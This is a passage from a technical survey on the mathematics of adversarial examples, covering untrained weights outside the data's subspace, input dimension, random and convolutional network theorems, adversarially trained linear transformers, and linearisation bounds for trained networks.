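Suppose all inputs, in training and in use, lie in a subspace P with d − ℓ dimensions. A linear classifier's weight vector w is the sum of a part w_P inside P and a part w_⊥ perpendicular to it. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is a scalar multiple of the input x. Gradient descent therefore changes only w_P and leaves w_⊥ at its initial value.

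Clean error can't reveal this. Since w_⊥·x is zero for every x in P, the scores are the same whatever w_⊥ is. But an attacker can leave P. A perturbation along w_⊥ reaches the boundary at a length of

|f(x)| / ‖w_⊥‖₂,

where f(x) is the score. The same direction works for every input, apart from its sign.

For example, suppose d is 1,000, P has 20 dimensions, and a typical input has length 32. Let u be a unit vector in P, and suppose every + input has component 10 along u and every − input has component −10. If the initial weights are independent with variance 1/d, a common choice, ‖w_⊥‖₂ is about √(980/1,000), or 0.99. Suppose training stops when w_P is 0.5u, so that every + input has a score of 5 and every − input has a score of −5.

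| Training | ‖w_⊥‖₂ | Shortest attack perpendicular to P | Shortest attack in any direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard initial weights | 0.99 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Initial weights one-tenth as large | 0.099 | 51 | 9.8 |
| Standard initial weights, with weight decay | 0.13 | 37 | 9.7 |
| Initial weights of zero | 0 | none | 10 |

All four classifiers have zero clean error. At an ℓ2 budget of 6, the first has 100% adversarial error and the other three have zero.

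Weight decay adds the penalty ½λ‖w‖₂² to the loss, so a step of size η multiplies w_⊥ by 1 − ηλ. The table uses the assumed values ηλ = 0.001 and 2,000 steps, which shrink w_⊥ to 14% of its initial length.

### Two-layer ReLU networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended this argument to networks with m hidden units. They trained only the first layer and kept each output weight at 1/√m or −1/√m. The gradient for each hidden unit's weight vector is again a multiple of the input, so the part of each vector perpendicular to P keeps its random initial value.

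If k of the units are active at an input, the network's gradient perpendicular to P has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)), with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). Because units switch on and off as the input moves, Melamed and colleagues attacked along a different direction from the gradient. They added the perpendicular weights of all units with negative output weights and subtracted those of all units with positive output weights. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so a step in this direction raises the input to every unit with a negative output weight and lowers the input to every unit with a positive one, while a step in the reverse direction does the opposite.

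This gives a universal direction in which some perturbation no longer than

8√2 · |f(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

changes the answer, where k′ counts the active units whose output weights have the opposite sign to the score. The linear formula has the same form without the factor 8√2 · m/k′, since ‖w_⊥‖₂ is about √(ℓ/d).

The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)ln(m²d). For MNIST-sized inputs, this allows at most three hidden units. With 150,528 input dimensions and 100 hidden units, ℓ must be about 67,000 or more. If nearly all directions in this larger example are perpendicular to P, a quarter of the units count toward k′, and the score is 5, the bound is about 226, more than half the length of an input whose coordinates are about 1. If half of the units are active, the first-order estimate from the gradient is only about 7, so the bound may be very loose.

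Smaller initial weights and weight decay reduce the perpendicular gradient, as in the linear case. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in three-layer networks, on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Reducing the first layer's initial weights increased the distance to the boundary for unrestricted and perpendicular attacks but barely changed it for attacks within the data's subspace.

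### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that leftover weights matter only because training stops early. When a classifier can separate the training data, the logistic loss keeps falling as the scores grow, so w_P grows without limit and w_⊥ becomes negligible beside it. In the linear example, doubling the score to 10 lengthens the shortest attack from 4.5 to 7.1, and the length approaches 10 as the score keeps growing. But the score grows only logarithmically with the number of training steps, so doubling it from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5.

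Their own explanation still holds at convergence. They distinguish the ambient dimension D, the number of input coordinates, from the intrinsic dimension d, the number of dimensions the data occupy locally. Their estimates of d range from 13 to 38 for MNIST, where D is 784, and from 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072.

In one model, each class consists of clusters that vary in d dimensions, and each cluster has its own random shift in all D dimensions. A two-layer ReLU network learns to use these shifts, which gives it weight in directions where the inputs within a cluster hardly vary. If the shifts keep the same overall length as D grows, the upper bound on the size of the ℓ2 attack in those directions falls and then levels off, while the bound for the ℓ∞ attack keeps falling toward zero.

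A linear classifier shows that this doesn't have to be a flaw. Suppose each class is one tight cluster, d is 100, and the two cluster centres and two shifts are perpendicular vectors of length 10. The best linear boundary is 7.1 from each cluster without the shifts and 10 with them, because the shifts help to separate the classes. The ℓ∞ budget needed for an attack can still fall as D grows, because the same difference is spread over more coordinates.

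#### Simulations and padded images

Haldar and colleagues simulated 1,000 training inputs with d = 100, increased D, and measured the attack size that reduced test accuracy to 10%. The required ℓ2 attack perpendicular to the data shrank and levelled off, as predicted, and unrestricted attacks relied increasingly on those directions. In a second simulation with D fixed at 2,000, robustness improved as d increased. Smaller initial weights and weight decay helped only slightly, which suggests that leftover weights weren't the main cause in these networks.

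Adding grey borders to MNIST images increases D without changing the distance between any two images. A border three pixels wide raises the number of pixels from 784 to 1,156. As the borders widened, smaller ℓ2 attacks could fool convolutional networks trained on the images, until the effect levelled off. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks also fell, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

A grey border differs slightly from unused dimensions. The border pixels all have the same value, so their weights in a linear classifier all receive the same update and together act as an additional intercept. If the border were black, coded as zero, these weights would receive no updates.

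### Directions in which the data vary slightly

Real images don't lie exactly in a small linear subspace. According to Melamed and colleagues, 153 directions contain 95% of the variance in MNIST, and 216 contain 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The data vary a little in the other directions, so training changes the weights there too, but slowly.

*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for logistic regression. Suppose two classes overlap in the high-variance directions, and only the low-variance directions separate them completely. Gradient descent must take small steps to stay stable in the high-variance directions, so it learns slowly in the low-variance ones. If the standard deviations differ by a factor of 30, the low-variance directions need about 900 times as many steps. Until training has run that long, the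 classifier puts too little weight on those directions and its boundary passes too close to the data.

Their proposed remedy is second-order training, which takes larger steps where the loss is flatter. On MNIST, an ordinary convolutional network trained this way for up to 1,000 passes through the data reached about 80% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3. An earlier network trained without attacks had reached 3.5%. The 80% figure was measured only with projected gradient descent, and the gradients may be too small for that attack to follow once training has driven the loss almost to zero. Networks with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling values between layers, showed no such improvement.

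Haldar and colleagues also note that reducing the data's dimension before training hasn't made networks as robust as expected. Because this step removes unused directions, the result suggests that they aren't the only cause of adversarial vulnerability.

### The same photographs at four resolutions

Comparisons between MNIST and larger photographs change the task as well as the number of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, avoided this by shrinking the same high-resolution images to squares with sides of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They used three datasets:

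- VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed;
- Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes;
- ResynthDB, with 17,411 images from ten AI image generators, where the task is to identify the generator.

At each resolution, they combined four types of network with four training regimes: no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising. This made 192 networks, each trained and tested at one resolution. For every correctly classified test image, an iterative gradient attack searched for the smallest perturbation that caused an error. For the most robust network at each resolution, the table gives the perturbation size that was enough to cause errors on 90% of these images. Sizes are root-mean-square changes in brightness steps out of 255, converted from the study's mean squared errors.

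| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ResynthDB | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

No network was always the most robust, but on Food-30 every combination of network and defence misclassified images after smaller changes at each higher resolution. Forcing a particular wrong answer took larger changes, and these also shrank as resolution increased.

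Whether attacks get easier as images get larger depends on how the perturbation is measured. A 400×400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64×64 one, so a small change to each value can add up to a long perturbation. The ℓ2 length corresponding to the table's values rises from 2.9 to 4.6 for VegSeed, from 2.0 to 5.2 for Food-30 and from 0.9 to 1.3 for ResynthDB. Per-pixel change better indicates what a person would notice, but at a fixed ℓ2 budget the larger images would look safer in these results.

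#### Why the concentration theorems don't apply

Some theorems based on concentration of measure predict that attacks become easier in higher dimensions if each class is spread widely over the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this condition by fitting a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most. For an average VegSeed class, the box has the same volume as a hypercube with sides of 0.45 at 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 pixels, where a side of 1 would span a pixel's full range. For classes this narrow, the theorem they examined gives no information about perturbations of realistic size. At 32 pixels, it would require a mean squared change of about 0.25, enough to turn a black-and-white image uniformly grey.

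The boxes are rough estimates. Each VegSeed class has only 300 photographs, so the researchers made 100 altered copies of each photograph, using changes such as rotation and cropping. These copies may miss much of the variation in new photographs. The test also stopped at 96 pixels because larger images would have needed too many samples. Narrow classes don't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since the classes may still be close together.

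### Geometry, data or networks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or properties of neural networks. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) argue that it comes from the networks. Their simplest case is a single linear unit with d inputs and initial weights of variance 1/d. If the typical size of the pixel values stays the same as d grows, so does the typical size of the output, but an ℓ∞ attack of size ε changes the output by about 0.8ε√d. They proved the same √d growth for most standard feedforward networks before training. In experiments, this growth persisted after training and faded under strong regularisation.

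Linear classifiers show that adding coordinates isn't enough to cause the trend. Replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies multiplies every ℓ2 distance by b, so the best linear classifier withstands the same change per pixel as before. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, enlarging images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side did not make attacks on a linear classifier less visible.

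*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that enlarging MNIST images in this way doesn't change the fundamental limits on any classifier's robustness. Yet networks trained normally on the enlarged images were far more vulnerable, which the paper attributes to weak training. With adversarial training, the results agreed with the theory.

Initial weights that training leaves unchanged could explain both results. The enlarged images still occupy at most 784 dimensions, so ordinary training of a linear classifier would never change most of its initial weights. Adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks penalises ‖w‖₂, so it tends to shrink those weights.

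The linear case can't establish that this happened in the 2026 networks. If the leftover weights had constant length and the scores stayed the same, the per-pixel change needed would fall by a factor of 6.25 between 64 and 400 pixels. The measured factors are between 2.4 and 4.7. But the convolutional networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and their filters cover small patches of an image, so few of their first-layer weights are likely to have gone untrained. Another network, based on the image model CLIP, resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so its number of inputs never changed. Smaller changes were still enough to make it misclassify Food-30 images at higher resolutions.

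Higher resolution also adds detail, and a network may rely on fine patterns that small perturbations can erase. Training new networks on the 64-pixel images enlarged to 400 pixels would separate this effect from that of having more coordinates, because the enlarged images would contain no new detail.

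## Simplified networks: random weights and linear transformers

The initial weights that training leaves in place can make a classifier vulnerable. An untrained neural network has only its random initial weights. It is already nonlinear, but its weights follow a simple, known distribution, so theorists can calculate how an attack affects it. This makes random networks a natural first test of whether results about linear classifiers carry over to deeper models.

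A random network's outputs are unrelated to the true classes, so its clean error is about 50%, and the results below concern the fooling rate instead. They hold for any fixed input and most choices of the weights, regardless of the data distribution. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) emphasizes that such results apply even to tasks for which a robust classifier exists. Bounds based on concentration of measure apply only to tasks where every classifier is vulnerable.

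### Why a short step changes the answer

Consider a two-layer network with k hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x),

where σ is the activation function, each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and the coordinates of each wᵢ are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d. Let the input have length √d, so that a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, trace the network's vulnerability to three facts:

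- The output is of order one. Each wᵢ·x is a standard normal variable, and the random signs make most of the k terms cancel, so their sum grows only as √k. For ReLU units, the output has variance ½.
- The gradient's length is of order one. The gradient is (1/√k) Σ aᵢσ′(wᵢ·x)wᵢ, each wᵢ has length of about 1, and the same cancellation occurs. For ReLU units, the length is about √½.
- The gradient changes little nearby. For a smooth activation, a step of length one changes it by roughly 1/√d at most, ignoring logarithmic factors.

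The score is therefore almost linear over short distances, and a step of order one along the gradient changes the score's sign. The input is √d times longer than that step.

For a wide ReLU network, the ratio of the output to the gradient's length behaves like a standard normal variable, just as it does for a linear classifier with random weights. In the limit of many inputs and many hidden units, this gives the chance that one step along the gradient changes the answer:

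| Step length | Chance that the answer changes | Share of an MNIST image's length | Share of a colour photograph's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 3.6% | 0.26% |
| 2 | 95% | 7.1% | 0.52% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 10.7% | 0.77% |

ReLU networks need a separate argument for the third fact, because their gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. But a short step switches few units. With 784 inputs, a step of length one in a direction unrelated to the weights switches about 1.1% of the units and changes the gradient by about 15% of its length. With 150,528 inputs, the same step changes the gradient by about 4% of its length.

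### From shrinking layers to any width

Daniely and Schacham gave the first proof, for fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers. They showed that the score's gradient can't become small anywhere near the input, so an attacker who keeps following it must change the answer within a path of length ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor. They didn't show the stronger result that the score is nearly linear.

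The proof requires each layer's width to be a vanishing fraction of the previous layer's. When a layer has far fewer outputs than inputs, a small change to its inputs can move the outputs in any direction, even if many of the inputs come from inactive units and can't change. This isn't possible in a layer with more outputs than inputs. If each of t layers turns a change of length one into a change of length at least c, the whole network's gradient has length at least cᵗ.

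Bubeck and colleagues removed the need for shrinking layers in two-layer networks and replaced the path with a single gradient step. For smooth activations, the number of hidden units k can range from a constant to nearly exponential in d. For ReLU, k must lie between about d(log d)² and exp(d^0.24), which leaves a gap around k = d between their result and the earlier one. They also note that in the ReLU case the fixed direction Σ aᵢwᵢ works for every input. Its cosine similarity with each gradient is about 0.71 in a wide network, so this universal perturbation must be about 1.4 times as long as a step along the gradient.

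*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the single-step result to any fixed number of layers. The narrowest layer only has to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. The proof has to control the gradient at every point in a ball around the input, and it relies on bottlenecks, which are layers narrower than all the layers before them. After a bottleneck, the image of the ball has at most as many dimensions as the bottleneck has units, so there are fewer distinct cases to check.

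Montanari and Wu drop the upper limit on width, so their result also covers infinitely wide networks. They allow any continuous, non-constant activation whose derivative exists and is continuous almost everywhere and grows at most polynomially. They prove that the score is nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than throughout a ball. This is not straightforward, because the gradient depends on the same weights as the score. But the gradient depends on the first layer's activation pattern only through the values wᵢ·x. Once those values are known, the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to x are still random, and the gradient is close to a fresh Gaussian vector.

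| Proof | Layers | Width | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed number | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | ReLU | Path along the gradient |
| Bubeck and colleagues | 2 | Less than exponential in d | Smooth | One step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | 2 | About d(log d)² to exp(d^0.24) | ReLU | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number | Narrowest layer above a power of the log of the widest | ReLU | One step |
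| Montanari and Wu | Any fixed number | Any, as long as it grows with d | Almost any continuous function | One step |

These theorems are asymptotic, and some do not apply to networks of realistic size. With every constant set to 1, the ReLU conditions of Bubeck and colleagues cannot all hold unless the input has more than about two million coordinates. The condition in the proof by Bartlett and colleagues has an exponent of 240 for each hidden layer. With one hidden layer and a constant of 1, it requires layers of about 10⁷⁸¹ units. The scaling argument is a better guide to networks of realistic size than the formal conditions. Bubeck and colleagues also report experiments in which the attack worked on random networks with more than two layers.

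### Very deep networks

All of these results apply to networks with a fixed number of layers as the input dimension d grows. Bartlett and colleagues proved that some limit on depth is necessary. In a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers of equal and suitable width, the output is almost the same for every input of a given length, so no perturbation that preserves the input's length changes the output's sign.

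The reason is that each random ReLU layer makes any two inputs more alike. If the angle between them is θ, the cosine of the angle after one wide layer is

(sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

The cosine between two perpendicular inputs starts at 0 and rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. Eventually the network's outputs for the two inputs become indistinguishable. For MNIST, the theorem's d³ is about 480 million layers, which is too many for a practical defence.

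Montanari and Wu point out that such a network is robust only because it gives every input the same answer. If a random network gives each answer on a substantial share of inputs, isoperimetry implies that most inputs have an adversarial example nearby. A single gradient step may still fail to find it, because the score gets rougher with depth.

### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position. A convolutional layer has far fewer independent random weights than a fully connected one, so the earlier proofs don't cover it. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) uses symmetry instead. Applying one rotation to the list of channel values at every position is equivalent to choosing different random weights in the first layer. A fixed input to a random network therefore behaves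 like a randomly rotated input to a fixed network. If the network assigns each label to a substantial share of these rotated inputs, isoperimetry implies that nearly all of them are close to a rotated input with the opposite label.

For odd activations such as tanh, only the first layer has to be random, and there can be any number of other layers, of any width. For ReLU, all the layers must be random and their number must be fixed. The proof doesn't provide a way to find the perturbation, whose size depends on the number of channels per position. A colour photograph has only three channels, which is too few for the bound to be informative.

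Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step of about 1/√N of the input's length is enough to produce an adversarial example, where N is the number of input values. Their theorem requires a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU. The number of channels must exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions, and it can't grow much from layer to layer. Image networks usually fail these channel conditions because they start with three colour channels and widen to dozens.

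### Lazy training and random features

Training moves the weights away from their random values, but in a very wide network each one may hardly move. In the two-layer network above, changing the score at one input by 1 takes a shift of only about 2/√(kd) in each active weight vector. With 784 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, that is less than 0.1% of the vector's length. If all the weights stay this close to where they began, the score follows its first-order approximation in the weights:

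f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + φ(x)·(change in the weights),

where f₀ is the initial network and φ(x) contains the derivatives of its score with respect to each weight. Theorists call this lazy training. In the related random-features regime, training changes only the output layer, and the features are the hidden units' outputs σ(wᵢ·x).

Both models are linear in fixed features, so theorists can analyse their training with the tools they use for linear classifiers. But the attacker's budget limits changes to the input, and the features are nonlinear in the input, so the exact dual-norm formula for adversarial error doesn't apply.

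Random networks remain partly vulnerable after lazy training. As in the networks that Melamed and colleagues studied, training doesn't change the part of the first-layer weights outside the span of the training inputs. With n < d training inputs, the part of the score's gradient outside that span barely changes either, and for ReLU units its length is about √(½(1 − n/d)). With 10,000 training photographs of 150,528 values each, the length is 0.68. An attacker can then reverse a score of 5 with a perturbation of length 7.3, or 1.9% of the photograph's length. This argument gives no useful bound for MNIST, because its 60,000 training images have only 784 pixels each and may span almost the whole space. The results by Dohmatob and colleagues on attacks in a few directions also extend to two-layer networks in the lazy regime.

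Montanari and Wu cite proofs that a two-layer network in the lazy regime generalises about as well as its infinitely wide limit once it has more parameters than training examples. The earlier theorems applied only to networks of limited width, which left open the odd possibility that exponentially wide networks are more robust than narrower ones that generalise equally well. Montanari and Wu prove that this is not the case for random networks.

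### When training changes the features

None of these theorems guarantees that the score stays nearly linear when a network learns new features, as many practical networks do. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether the score stays nearly linear in trained networks.

Learned features can make a network much more robust than any linear classifier. Suppose there are 100 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions, 50 from each class, all perpendicular to each other and of length 100. The best linear boundary is only 10 from each of them. A ReLU network can instead have one hidden unit for each example, which switches on only when the input is more than halfway aligned with that example:

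f(x) = Σ 2yᵢ max(xᵢ·x/d − ½, 0).

An attacker can change the network's classification of a training input only by switching that input's unit off or another unit on, and either requires a perturbation of length at least 50.

Gradient descent is unlikely to find this network. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, further training on the logistic loss tends to favour networks that reach a given score with small weights, a tendency called implicit bias. The network with 100 units has a total squared weight of about 200 when its layers are balanced. A network with two units, one that adds up the + examples and one that adds up the − examples, gives the same scores on the training inputs with a total of 0.28. The two-unit network's boundary is only 10 from each training input, no farther than the linear classifier's.

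Gal Vardi and colleagues proved in 2022 that this is a general problem for some two-layer ReLU networks. By Montanari and Wu's summary, if gradient flow reaches a network that classifies the whole training set correctly, that network is non-robust when there are at most √d training examples. For colour photographs, √d is 388, far below the size of most training sets. The vulnerability comes from what the network has learned, so removing leftover initial weights wouldn't fix it.

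### Linear transformers that learn from a prompt

Including attacks in training also affects whether it finds a robust solution. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves this for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The model learns in context, meaning it uses labelled examples in its prompt to classify a new input, the query, without changing its weights.

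Each task consists of two equally common Gaussian classes with means Uμ and −Uμ and covariance UΣUᵀ. All tasks share μ and Σ, but each has its own random rotation or reflection U. The prompt contains N unmodified examples, and the attacker may perturb only the query, within an ℓ2 budget smaller than ‖μ‖₂. Adversarial pretraining fits one set of weights to many such tasks, and the model is then tested on new tasks.

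#### The optimal rule

By the earlier result for Gaussian classes, the best weights in the task's own coordinates are w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z, of length ε, is the strongest attack's shift of the class means. Under an ℓ2 attack, z points along w, so z = τw for some number τ. Then Σw = μ − τw, which gives

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, with τ‖w‖₂ = ε.

Without an attack, τ is zero and the rule is the usual Σ⁻¹μ, which gives large weights to coordinates with little noise. As the budget grows, τ grows, and the rule relies more on coordinates with a strong signal.

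For example, if μ is (2, 0.5), the two coordinates have independent noise with variances 1 and 0.04, and the budget is 0.5, then τ is 0.17.

| Rule | Weights | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | (2, 0.5) | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Σ⁻¹μ | (2, 12.5) | 0.07% | 11.0% |
| (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ | (1.7, 2.4) | 0.5% | 3.8% |

#### How the layers compute it

The transformer stores the prompt as a matrix with one column per example, the input above its label, and a zero where the query's label should be. With a simple choice of weights, the first layer adds a multiple of

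(1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ·(query)

to that zero. This is the averaged-sample classifier, the first rule in the table. The same layer also updates the labels of the examples, so the next layer can bring in the covariance. After L layers, the transformer can use combinations of μ, Σμ and so on up to Σ^(L−1)μ. The optimal weights are such a combination when L is at least r, the number of different noise variances among the directions that carry signal. In the example r is 2, and the weights are approximately 4.9μ − 4.0Σμ.

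The examples never attend to the query, so for any fixed prompt this transformer is exactly a linear classifier of the query, and the formula for a given linear classifier's adversarial error applies to it. The new part is that one set of transformer weights produces the right linear classifier for each task.

#### What "optimal" means

Kumano compares the transformer's adversarial error with the lowest that any classifier could reach on the same task with the same budget, even one built with exact knowledge of the task's distribution. If L is at least r and pretraining finds a global minimum of the adversarial loss, the transformer's error exceeds that lowest error by at most order 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of pretraining tasks. The constants depend on the dimension and the distribution.

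Pretraining without attacks doesn't reach this minimum when r is at least 2, even with unlimited tasks and examples. It leads to the rule Σ⁻¹μ, which in the example above has an adversarial error 7 percentage points higher than the best rule. When r is 1, both rules point along μ, so pretraining without attacks does reach the minimum.

Gradient descent might not find the global minimum. Kumano proves that gradient flow leads to an optimal rule only for two layers with r at most 2, when training changes a single matrix in the last layer. The transformer also shows the sample-size gap that Schmidt and colleagues found. To come within the same fixed distance of the lowest possible error, it needs one example in the prompt when there is no attack, but on the order of √d examples when there is an attack.

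In simulations with 100 dimensions, r = 10 and a budget of 0.8, an adversarially trained ten-layer transformer essentially reached the minimum. A two-layer one came close, so the condition on depth is sufficient but not necessary. A ten-layer transformer trained without attacks stayed far from the minimum. These simulations used 40,000 pretraining tasks and 100,000 examples per prompt.

#### What the model leaves out

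A standard transformer passes its attention scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Kumano's model uses the raw scores instead. It also has no feedforward layers between the attention layers and no normalisation, and these omissions keep its output linear in the query. Its inputs are vectors of numbers rather than the discrete tokens a language model takes. The theorem does not cover an attacker who can alter the examples in the prompt.

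The new tasks differ from the pretraining tasks only in orientation, so pretraining can fix the coefficients of μ, Σμ and the other terms, and the prompt only has to provide the class means and the covariance in the new orientation. If μ, Σ or the budget changed, the right value of τ would generally change too, and the theorem doesn't show that the transformer would adjust. Kumano discloses that generative AI supplied critical ingredients of the proofs, and reports having checked all of them independently.

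Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention on pairs of image classes and tested them on classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256 photographs, adversarial pretraining lowered the measured adversarial error from 76.2% to 37.6% and raised the clean error from 22.0% to 25.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, the adversarial error fell from 72.4% to 47.2%, and the clean error rose from 22.6% to 33.0%. The lowest possible error on these images is unknown, so the results can't show whether the softmax transformers are close to optimal.

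## Bounds for trained deep networks

The linear formula for adversarial error can still give information about a trained network whose score isn't approximately linear, as long as the formula allows for the score's nonlinearity.

### The linear formula with an error term

Let f be the score of a two-class network and y the true class, written as +1 or −1. For a perturbation δ of an input x, the first-order approximation of the score is f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ. The linearisation gap g(x) is the largest difference between this approximation and the true score f(x + δ) over all δ within the budget.

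If the approximation were exact, an attacker could lower yf(x) by ε‖∇f(x)‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm. The true score differs from the approximation by at most g(x). The lowest value of yf(x + δ) that the attacker can reach is therefore within g(x) of yf(x) − ε‖∇f(x)‖_q. The input counts as wrong when this lowest value is zero or negative, so

P( yf(x) + g(x) ≤ ε‖∇f(x)‖_q ) ≤ adversarial error ≤ P( yf(x) − g(x) ≤ ε‖∇f(x)‖_q ).

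For a linear classifier, g is zero and both sides equal the exact formula. When g is large, the left side can exclude inputs that the network misclassifies even without an attack. However, adversarial error is never below clean error, so clean error is also a lower bound.

For example, suppose yf(x) is Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the gradient has dual norm 1 at every input, and the budget is 1. The limits on adversarial error then depend on the gap as follows.

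| Gap at every input | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 0.13% | 99.9% |

The formula determines the adversarial error to within about one percentage point when the gap is 0.1, but when the gap is 5, the error could be anywhere between the clean error and nearly 100%.

The formula is more reliable for smaller budgets. As before, if the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gap under an ℓ2 attack is at most Lε²/2. Halving the budget ε therefore halves the attack's first-order effect but quarters the bound on the gap.

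In a ReLU network, the gap is zero as long as no hidden unit switches on or off. A unit with input z switches at a distance of |z|/‖∇z‖₂ if no other unit switches first. The smallest of these distances over all hidden units is therefore the radius of a ball in which the whole network is linear. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) computes this radius and trains networks to make it larger.

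The ball is usually tiny. In a wide random network with inputs of length √d, the distances to the switching points behave like the absolute values of standard normal variables. With 10,000 units, the smallest distance is about 0.0001, while an attack on such a network needs a step of about 1. A larger ball doesn't by itself make a network robust because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a gradient can be stable and still be large.

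### Testing the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples requires the score to be nearly linear between an image and its adversarial version. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this on ReLU networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*.

Their algorithm follows a straight line from one input to another. In the first layer, each unit's input changes at a constant rate along the line, so a division gives the point where it crosses zero and the unit switches. These points cut the line into pieces. The algorithm repeats this within each piece for each later layer, until it has found every stretch on which the whole network is linear. This takes seconds for networks with over 60,000 units, but more than an hour for very large ImageNet networks.

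For each image, they drew one line to an adversarial version, which the fast gradient sign method had altered so that the network misclassified it, and another line of the same length in a random direction. They then counted the linear pieces per unit of length on both lines. For one photograph of a bird, the counts were 213 toward the adversarial version and 129 in the random direction. The table gives the median ratio between the two counts. DiffAI trains networks using proven bounds on the effect of every allowed perturbation instead of attacked images.

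| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 1.67 |

In all but one case, the network switched between linear pieces more often on the way to an adversarial example than in a random direction. But the linear explanation doesn't require both images to lie in the same piece, because a line can cross many pieces with almost the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged this and compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line to its adversarial version. The average error was over 250%, and they concluded that this falsified the explanation's main assumption.

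That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports, because a gradient can change a lot without affecting the score along the line. For example, the score u + 10uv has gradient (1, 0) at u = v = 0, so the attack moves along u. At u = 0.5 the gradient is (1, 5), a change of 500%, but the score along the attack is still u. This nonlinearity adds to the gap g, since an attacker could use it by moving in both u and v, but it doesn't prevent the simple gradient attack from working as the linear explanation predicts.

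*Neural Expansion* (2026) also found that a small, fully connected network trained on MNIST was least linear in the directions that matter most to an attacker. Using 50 images, it measured how far an image could move in each of many directions before the cosine similarity between the network's outputs and their linear approximation fell below 0.95. In the trained network, this distance was about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and about 1.2 in the least sensitive. Before training, it was between 0.2 and 0.4 in every direction.

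These distances are short compared with some common attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST allows a perturbation of length 7, and a budget of 0.01 allows one of length 0.28. In a network like this one, near-linearity could explain why attacks with very small perturbations succeed, but a perturbation that uses the full budget of 0.25 extends far beyond the nearly linear region.

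This fits *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026), which argues that adversarial examples with a small ℓ2 length relative to the input lie where the network is approximately linear, and computes such examples from a linearisation of the trained network. So the linear explanation may hold for small perturbation budgets but not for large ones. Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers and may not carry over to the much larger models now in use.

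### Estimating the distance to the boundary

An input's margin, |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖_q, is a first-order estimate of its distance from the decision boundary. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) used this estimate as a heuristic for nonlinear models, without a guarantee.

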